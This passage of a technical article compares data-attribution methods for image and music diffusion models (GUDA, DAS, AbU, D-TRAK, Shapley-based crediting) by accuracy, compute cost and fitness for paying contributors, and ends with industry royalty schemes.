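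GUDA's lead over DAS is about 22 pictures, too few to show that it is the better method. DAS scores single images, so on this dataset averaging single-image scores identified the main class about as well as a method designed for groups. This fits Koh and colleagues' finding that a sum of individual scores can rank groups correctly even when it gets the size of their effects wrong.

How DAS combines image scores into a class score affects the result more than the choice between DAS and GUDA. Averaging the ten highest scores in each class gave 69.3%, the median gave 65.5%, and the single highest score gave 62.5%. Sums and averages give the same ranking here because every class has 5,000 images, so the experiment can't show which would be closer to retraining when groups differ in size. If one artist has ten paintings and another has a thousand, a sum would favour the larger portfolio and an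 average would ignore its size.

GUDA's result depends just as much on how it unlearns. Unlearning with ESD, which erases concepts by steering the model's predictions away from them, lowered the agreement by almost 11 points. Using ten passes of ReTrack instead of twenty lowered it to 61.0%, and reducing the weight on forgetting to a tenth lowered it to 52.0%. Someone without reference models would have trouble telling which settings work well.

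All the rankings are weak below the top class. A method that named the right top class 72.7% of the time and ordered the others at random would have a top-three overlap of about 43%, not far below GUDA's 47.5%. GUDA also benefits from using the ELBO, as the reference does. When Murata and colleagues switched the reference to estimated log-probabilities, GUDA and DAS still named the right top class about equally often, at 64.5% and 63.9%, but GUDA's rank correlation fell to 0.187, below DAS's 0.236 and D-TRAK's 0.260.

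The paper also tested groups with unclear boundaries by moving 5% of each class into other classes and retraining the reference models. Agreement on the top class fell to 67.3% for GUDA and 66.6% for DAS. Overlapping groups, such as an artist who works in two styles, remain untested.

### Sixteen painting styles

The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and UnlearnCanvas, a dataset with 400 pictures of the same 20 subjects in each of 60 styles. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on all 60 styles and tested attribution for the first 16 alphabetically, from Abstractionism to Defoliation. Their prompts described each style's appearance instead of naming it, as in "An artwork of Horses, with intricate, repeating, symmetrical". The descriptions of several styles share words, so some of the 320 generated pictures mixed styles.

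| Method | Top style | Top three | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 40.5% | 0.239 |
| CLIP similarity | 33.8% | 29.1% | 0.117 |
| AbU, summed over each style | 4.7% | 24.9% | 0.147 |
| Random order | 6.25% | 18.75% | 0 |

GUDA's lead over CLIP similarity is much clearer here than on CIFAR-10, and its second and third choices are also informative. But the comparison leaves out DAS, which matched GUDA on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show that unlearning whole groups beats averaging good single-image scores.

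The reference models also provide a narrower test than those for CIFAR-10. Each one started from the public Stable Diffusion weights and was fine-tuned on 59 styles. Stable Diffusion had already trained on a vast number of web images, which surely included Cubist paintings, so the reference shows only the effect of leaving Cubism out of the fine-tuning. It is probably also easier for unlearning to imitate a short fine-tuning run than training from scratch. Each style has only one reference model, and the paper doesn't report how often a second set of reference models would give the same top style, so the highest achievable agreement is unknown.

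AbU's top style matched the reference's for about 15 of the 320 pictures, slightly fewer than random guessing would match. Wang and colleagues designed AbU to rank single images for one query, not to compare groups. To limit computation, the test added up scores for only 20 of the 400 images in each style. Such a sample could easily miss a few strongly influential paintings, and measurement noise in the other scores would then dominate the sum. AbU's top-three overlap and rank correlation are somewhat above chance, so its scores may contain some information about styles, but not enough to identify the most influential one.

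### Sharing credit among contributors

GUDA removes the problem of near-duplicates within a group but not between groups. If two artists paint in almost the same style, both receive low scores. For this reason, as *GUDA* acknowledges, its scores aren't additive, which makes them a poor basis for dividing a payment.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, deals with this case. If $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the data of the contributors in $S$, contributor $i$ out of $n$ receives

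$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average amount that $i$ adds when contributors join in random order. If two interchangeable artists are each worth 6 alone and also 6 together, whoever joins first adds 6 and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets 3, whereas leave-one-out scoring would give both zero.

With $n$ contributors there are $2^n$ possible subsets. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* samples some of them and briefly fine-tunes a smaller, pruned model on each instead of retraining. It credits contributors for a property of the generator's whole output, such as aesthetic quality, rather than for a particular picture. For 258 Post-Impressionist artists, it reached an LDS of 61%, compared with 11% for summed D-TRAK scores, partly because D-TRAK wasn't designed to predict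 aesthetic quality. Removing one contributor at a time gave 31% with 20 contributors but only 4% with the 258 artists, so GUDA may also do poorly on hundreds of individual artists.

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids training altogether. It imitates a model trained on some of the artists by generating pictures from the original model using only those artists' prompts. In the paper's own test on the same 258 artists, this reached an LDS of 39%, compared with 19% for the pruning method. The method assumes that removing one artist's paintings hardly changes the pictures generated from another artist's prompts. If a painter's work mainly improved pictures generated from other artists' prompts, the method would give that painter no credit.

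## What does attribution cost, and does it work on large models?

A platform can share the income from each picture among contributors only if attribution costs much less than the picture earns. Wang and colleagues report that image generators typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture. In their 2025 timings on one A100 processor, the COCO generator took 21.5 seconds to make a picture, and AbU then took 2.28 hours to attribute it, about 380 times as long. If the processor rents for about $2 an hour, attribution would cost about $4.56, or 46 to 91 times the price of the picture.

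### Where the time goes

Unlearning accounts for very little of that time. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that unlearning a picture from the COCO generator took two minutes, while measuring the loss on all the training photographs took 20 hours. Each query produces a different unlearned model, so the loss on every photograph has to be measured again for each new query.

MUCS has the same imbalance. On COCO, its unlearning takes 109 steps on average, with 200 noisy images per step, or 21,800 in total. Its scoring runs two models on 100 noisy versions of every photograph, which adds up to almost 24 million forward passes. Storing the original model's losses, which would take up only about 47 MB, would eliminate nearly half of these passes in later queries, as long as all queries used the same noise. However, the pseudo-code that Serrà and colleagues published recomputes the losses for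 each query.

Influence functions and similarity searches go through the training set only once, before the first query. The 2025 timings show how the methods trade time for storage:

| Method | Time per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| AbU | 2.28 hours | 438 MB |
| AbU+ | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB |
| TRAK, with 20 models | 3.76 minutes | 290 GB |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB |
| Pixel similarity | 0.6 seconds | 19 GB |
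| DINOv2 similarity | 27.9 milliseconds | 464 MB |
| DINO similarity | 11.6 milliseconds | 354 MB |

The COCO photographs take up 19 GB, which is less than the data D-TRAK stores about them. At the same assumed rental price, a D-TRAK query would cost about 2.6 cents, still about half of a 5-cent sale. Only the similarity searches cost almost nothing, but they were less accurate than D-TRAK or AbU+ in the retraining tests on COCO.

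### Why published timings disagree

In 2026, Serrà and colleagues published timings in which D-TRAK was slower than AbU on CIFAR-10 and COCO, and only slightly faster on ArtBench10. They measured the minutes per query on a single H100, a newer processor:

| Dataset | MUCS | Forward-INF | AbU | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.8 | 34.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ArtBench10 | 24.2 | 36.1 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
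| COCO | 56.5 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 101.1 | 113.9 |

D-TRAK's time on COCO is 101 minutes in the 2026 figures, 130 times the 46.7 seconds in the 2025 figures. Computing the gradient of one query can't take that long, so the 2026 time almost certainly includes computing the gradients of the training images, which the 2025 time leaves out. If the training gradients account for most of the 101 minutes, D-TRAK's total time would be lower than MUCS's from the second query on, because D-TRAK could reuse those gradients and MUCS would have to start again. The 2026 figures are therefore more useful for attributing a single picture, and the 2025 figures for attributing thousands.

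The two tests also used different generators, a latent diffusion model in 2025 and a transformer that worked directly on the pixels of 64 × 64 images in 2026. Serrà and colleagues gave every method 100 noise samples and reduced D-TRAK's gradients to 16,384 numbers instead of 32,768.

Wang and colleagues reported 20 hours for scoring in 2024 but only 2.28 hours for the whole query in 2025, using the same generator and the same type of processor. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from more efficient code or from averaging over fewer noise samples.

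### Training an embedding to predict AbU+'s ranks

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang et al., 2025) tries to get AbU+'s rankings at the speed of a similarity search. It trains a small network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a computer can compare quickly. The network is meant to place a training photograph's embedding close to the query's whenever AbU+ would rank that photograph highly.

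The network learns from examples of AbU+'s rankings. Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from COCO prompts and used DINO features to find the 10,000 most similar photographs for each. AbU+ then scored only this shortlist, which took 15 minutes per picture instead of two hours and gave 50 million ranks in total.

The shortlist would leave out an influential photograph that looks nothing like the picture. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the retraining test with AbU+ restricted to shortlisted photographs. With 500 or 1,000 photographs removed, the query's loss rose as much as with the full ranking. With 4,000 removed, it rose by $9.7\times10^{-3}$ instead of $10.7\times10^{-3}$. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a significant drop, but the shortlist seems to miss some photographs that matter when the removed set is large.

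Each photograph's place in the ranking, divided by the length $K$ of the shortlist, gives a target $\pi_i$ between $1/K$ for the most influential photograph and 1 for the least. The network's prediction depends on the angle between the two embeddings:

$$r_i=\cos\big(f(\hat z),f(z_i)\big),\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a r_i+b)}}$$

Here $f$ produces the embedding, $r_i$ is the cosine similarity, and $a$ and $b$ are two numbers that the network learns. Training minimises the cross-entropy

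$$-\pi_i\log p_i-(1-\pi_i)\log(1-p_i),$$

which is lowest when the prediction $p_i$ equals the target. Suppose $a=-10$ and $b=5$. A photograph with a similarity of 0.9 then gets a predicted rank of 0.018, or about 180th out of 10,000, while one with a similarity of 0.5 lands in the middle.

The network has only three layers. Its input consists of features from two pretrained models, DINO for the image and CLIP for its caption or prompt. For one in ten training examples, Wang and colleagues used a random photograph from outside the shortlist and gave it the worst possible rank, so that the network also learned to recognise irrelevant photographs. This raised its mean average precision from 0.709 to 0.724, where 1 means that AbU+'s top 1,000 photographs fill the first 1,000 places of the predicted ranking.

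Once the network is ready, it computes an embedding of 768 numbers for every photograph, and the stored embeddings take up 354 MB. For a new query, it computes one more embedding and the closest stored ones are looked up. This takes 18.7 milliseconds, about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and more than 400,000 times faster than AbU+.

### What the embedding keeps and loses

Wang and colleagues also tested the embedding by retraining. Removing the 500 photographs it ranked highest raised the query's loss by $5.28\times10^{-3}$, compared with $5.83\times10^{-3}$ for AbU+ and $3.51\times10^{-3}$ for random removal. The embedding thus kept 76% of AbU+'s advantage over chance. The same calculation for the other measures, and for the DINO and caption features without any training, gives:

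| Share of AbU+'s advantage over random removal | Untrained features | Trained embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, 500 removed | 59% | 76% |
| Loss, 4,000 removed | 63% | 81% |
| Pixel error, 500 removed | 35% | 45% |
| Pixel error, 4,000 removed | 51% | 64% |
| CLIP similarity, 500 removed | 62% | 69% |
| CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed | 76% | 88% |

Training improved every metric, but most of the performance comes from features that existed before AbU+ was run. With 500 photographs removed, the improvements in pixel error and CLIP similarity are smaller than the standard errors. The improvement in loss is clearer. It brings the embedding close to D-TRAK, and the embedding takes a tiny fraction of the time per query.

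Preparing the embedding on COCO took 1,250 GPU-hours to produce the training rankings and one more to train the network. Running AbU+ directly would take the same time for about 550 queries, so the embedding saves time only for a service that handles more than that. The rankings also come from one generator. A company that replaces that generator would presumably need new rankings, because the new model may have learned differently from the same photographs.

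The embedding also discards the size of AbU+'s scores, because the network is trained to predict only their ranks. Suppose AbU+ gives three photographs scores of 90, 5 and 5.1 for one picture and 34, 32 and 33 for another. The ranks are the same, although the first picture depends almost entirely on one photograph and the second depends on all three about equally. If 10 cents were shared in proportion to the scores, the first photograph would earn about 9 cents for one picture and 3.4 cents for the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this loss and tried training the network to predict the scores themselves, but its accuracy fell to 0.009, about what a random ordering would achieve.

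### Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues then applied the same procedure to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. The queries came from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures people had made with Stable Diffusion. Scoring 100,000 images with AbU+ took 15 hours per query. At that rate, scoring all of LAION-400M for one picture would take about 60,000 hours, or almost seven years, on one processor.

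Attribution at this scale therefore requires a shortlist. For each query, the procedure used CLIP to find the 100,000 most similar images in LAION, or 0.025% of the collection. AbU+ then scored a random fifth of each shortlist for the 5,050 queries used in training and validation, which took 15,150 GPU-hours. Ranking the whole collection for a single query would take four times as much computation.

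The trained embedding predicted AbU+'s ranks on new pictures better than the untrained features did, and its accuracy was still rising when the training data ran out. This shows that AbU+ produces a consistent pattern on a large model, because no embedding could predict scores that were pure noise.

But a consistent pattern may not reflect influence, because if AbU+ consistently ranked the wrong images highly, the embedding would learn to do the same. On COCO, retraining confirmed that the images AbU+ ranked highly mattered. Retraining Stable Diffusion for each query would take far too much computation, and Wang and colleagues say on their project page that the accuracy of these rankings remains hard to verify. They also point to studies suggesting that influence-based methods may work less well on very large models.

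The top-ranked images raise some doubt because they match the prompt's wording more than the picture's appearance. One prompt mentioned a lunar sage and magical owls, and AbU+ ranked scenes full of owls highest even though the generated picture contained none. For a picture with the prompt "warrior helmet", the top-ranked images showed helmets instead of faces wearing them. Text features were also necessary for predicting AbU+'s ranks on Stable Diffusion, while on COCO image features became the better predictor after training.

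The owl images may have affected the picture even though no owl appears in it, because the query includes the prompt, and a model never trained on owls might respond differently to the whole sentence. A less favourable explanation is that AbU+ mainly detects images whose captions use the text-processing weights in a similar way, since those are the only weights it changes. This can't fully explain the result, because AbU+ changed the same kind of weights on COCO without favouring text so strongly. Removing the owl images and retraining would show whether they affected the picture, but retraining a model of this size is too expensive.

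A single unlearning step may also be too few for large models. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that customised versions of Stable Diffusion needed 100 steps, which worked much better than one. They suggested that larger models need stronger restraint and respond better to many small steps. With 100 steps, unlearning one picture took two hours, and scoring took another 16. Their 2025 paper used a single step on Stable Diffusion and didn't compare it with 100. At two hours per query, 100 steps would have added about 10,000 GPU-hours to the training rankings alone.

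A single unlearning step may be no worse than more steps. The customised models had learned their exemplars last and very thoroughly, so those exemplars may have been harder to unlearn than an ordinary picture. A single step also changes the model less, which fits better with the argument that forgetting works equally in both directions. But each loss measurement on Stable Diffusion used only 10 noise samples, compared with 100 on COCO, so a small change in loss would be harder to detect. The customised models could partly check whether one step is enough, since they share the same base model and their exemplars are known. If AbU+ with one step failed to find the exemplars, there would be little reason to trust its rankings for other pictures.

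### A large-scale test in music

In the largest use of unlearning-based attribution outside images, Choi and colleagues applied AbU to a text-to-music diffusion model trained on 115,000 tracks, or 4,356 hours of music. For each generated track, unlearning took 20 minutes on one H100 and scoring took another five hours on eight H100s, about 40 GPU-hours in all.

To choose the settings, Choi and colleagues unlearned 40 training tracks, one at a time, and checked whether each came first in its own ranking. One unlearning step worked best. Changing only the key and value matrices had worked best for images on COCO, but here it put the right track at position 103 on average. Changing all the transformer layers put it first every time, so the best weights to change depend on the model.

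The model processes about two minutes of audio at a time, so shorter tracks end in silence. When the unlearning included this silence, the model forgot it more than the music, and the average position of the right track fell to 6,616. Leaving silence out of both unlearning and scoring fixed that, but some very short tracks then appeared in the rankings for many different targets. Choi and colleagues therefore left silence out of the unlearning but kept it in the scoring.

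Like the leaked-image tests, this check shows only that the method can find an exact copy. For new music, Choi and colleagues generated 16 tracks and compared AbU's scores with those of similarity methods. They did not retrain the model without the top-ranked tracks, so the experiment shows that the method can run at this scale but not that it finds the right sources. Complete Music Update (2026), a music industry news service, described a fairly big gap between the headlines about the research and what the paper demonstrates.

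Independent evidence is still missing. *TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) built a benchmark from 648 music models, each fine-tuned on a few known clips. It tested only methods that compare how the clips sound, and found them unreliable. It left out methods that need access to the model, including the one by Choi and colleagues, because their code was not available and they were often tied to particular models and training data.

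### What paying contributors would require

Fair payment requires scores whose sizes are meaningful, not just a correct list or ranking of influential images. The scores must be comparable between pictures. They must also handle near-duplicates sensibly, which single-image scores do not. Since a small difference in a score would change what someone earns, rerunning the method with different noise should give almost the same scores.

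Another difficulty is that some training examples score highly for almost everything. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, examined this in four music models that generate sound piece by piece instead of by denoising. After putting the scores for each output on a common scale, they split the score of training example $i$ for output $t$ into three parts:

$$z_{it}=z_i^{\text{global}}+z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{group}}+z_{it}^{\text{specific}}$$

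The global part is the example's average score over all outputs. The group part is what the example adds for a cluster $c(t)$ of outputs with similar scores, and the specific part is the remainder. Suppose song A scores 4 for each of four outputs, while song B scores 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both score 4 for the last output, but if we ignore the group part, A's score is entirely global, while B's is 1 global and 3 specific. Payments based on raw scores would give A and B the same amount for that output and would also pay A for the other three.

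Han and colleagues found global and group influence in every combination of model and attribution method they tried. None of those methods used unlearning, but AbU had a similar problem in the 2026 image test, where it chose many of the same images for every query. Global scores can still be correct. When Han and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples at each level and retrained, the results indicated a real effect at that level. A platform could reasonably pay for global influence from a general fund and for specific influence picture by picture, but it would first have to distinguish the two.

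AbU, MUCS and influence functions all need the generator's weights and training data, so usually only the company that owns the generator can compute or check the scores. An artist who disputed a payment based on them would have to rely on the company's calculation or on an outside auditor with the same access.

In 2026, the music industry began to set up payment systems anyway. In July, SOCAN, a Canadian organisation that collects royalties for more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, announced a partnership with the start-up Musical AI. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), creators will have to opt in, and Musical AI will report how much each work influenced a generated track. Those reports can be used in calculating royalties. Payment seems to be some way off, judging by the headline of Hypebot's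 *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026).

The South Korean start-up Neutune scans generated tracks for source material and provides attribution for AI remixes. In *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* (Pyo, 2026), its chief executive, Lee Jong-pil, said that the technology was ready and that consent and licensing were the unresolved problems. Research on music attribution gives less reason for confidence in the technology. There is no public sign that any image generator uses unlearning to decide what to pay contributors.
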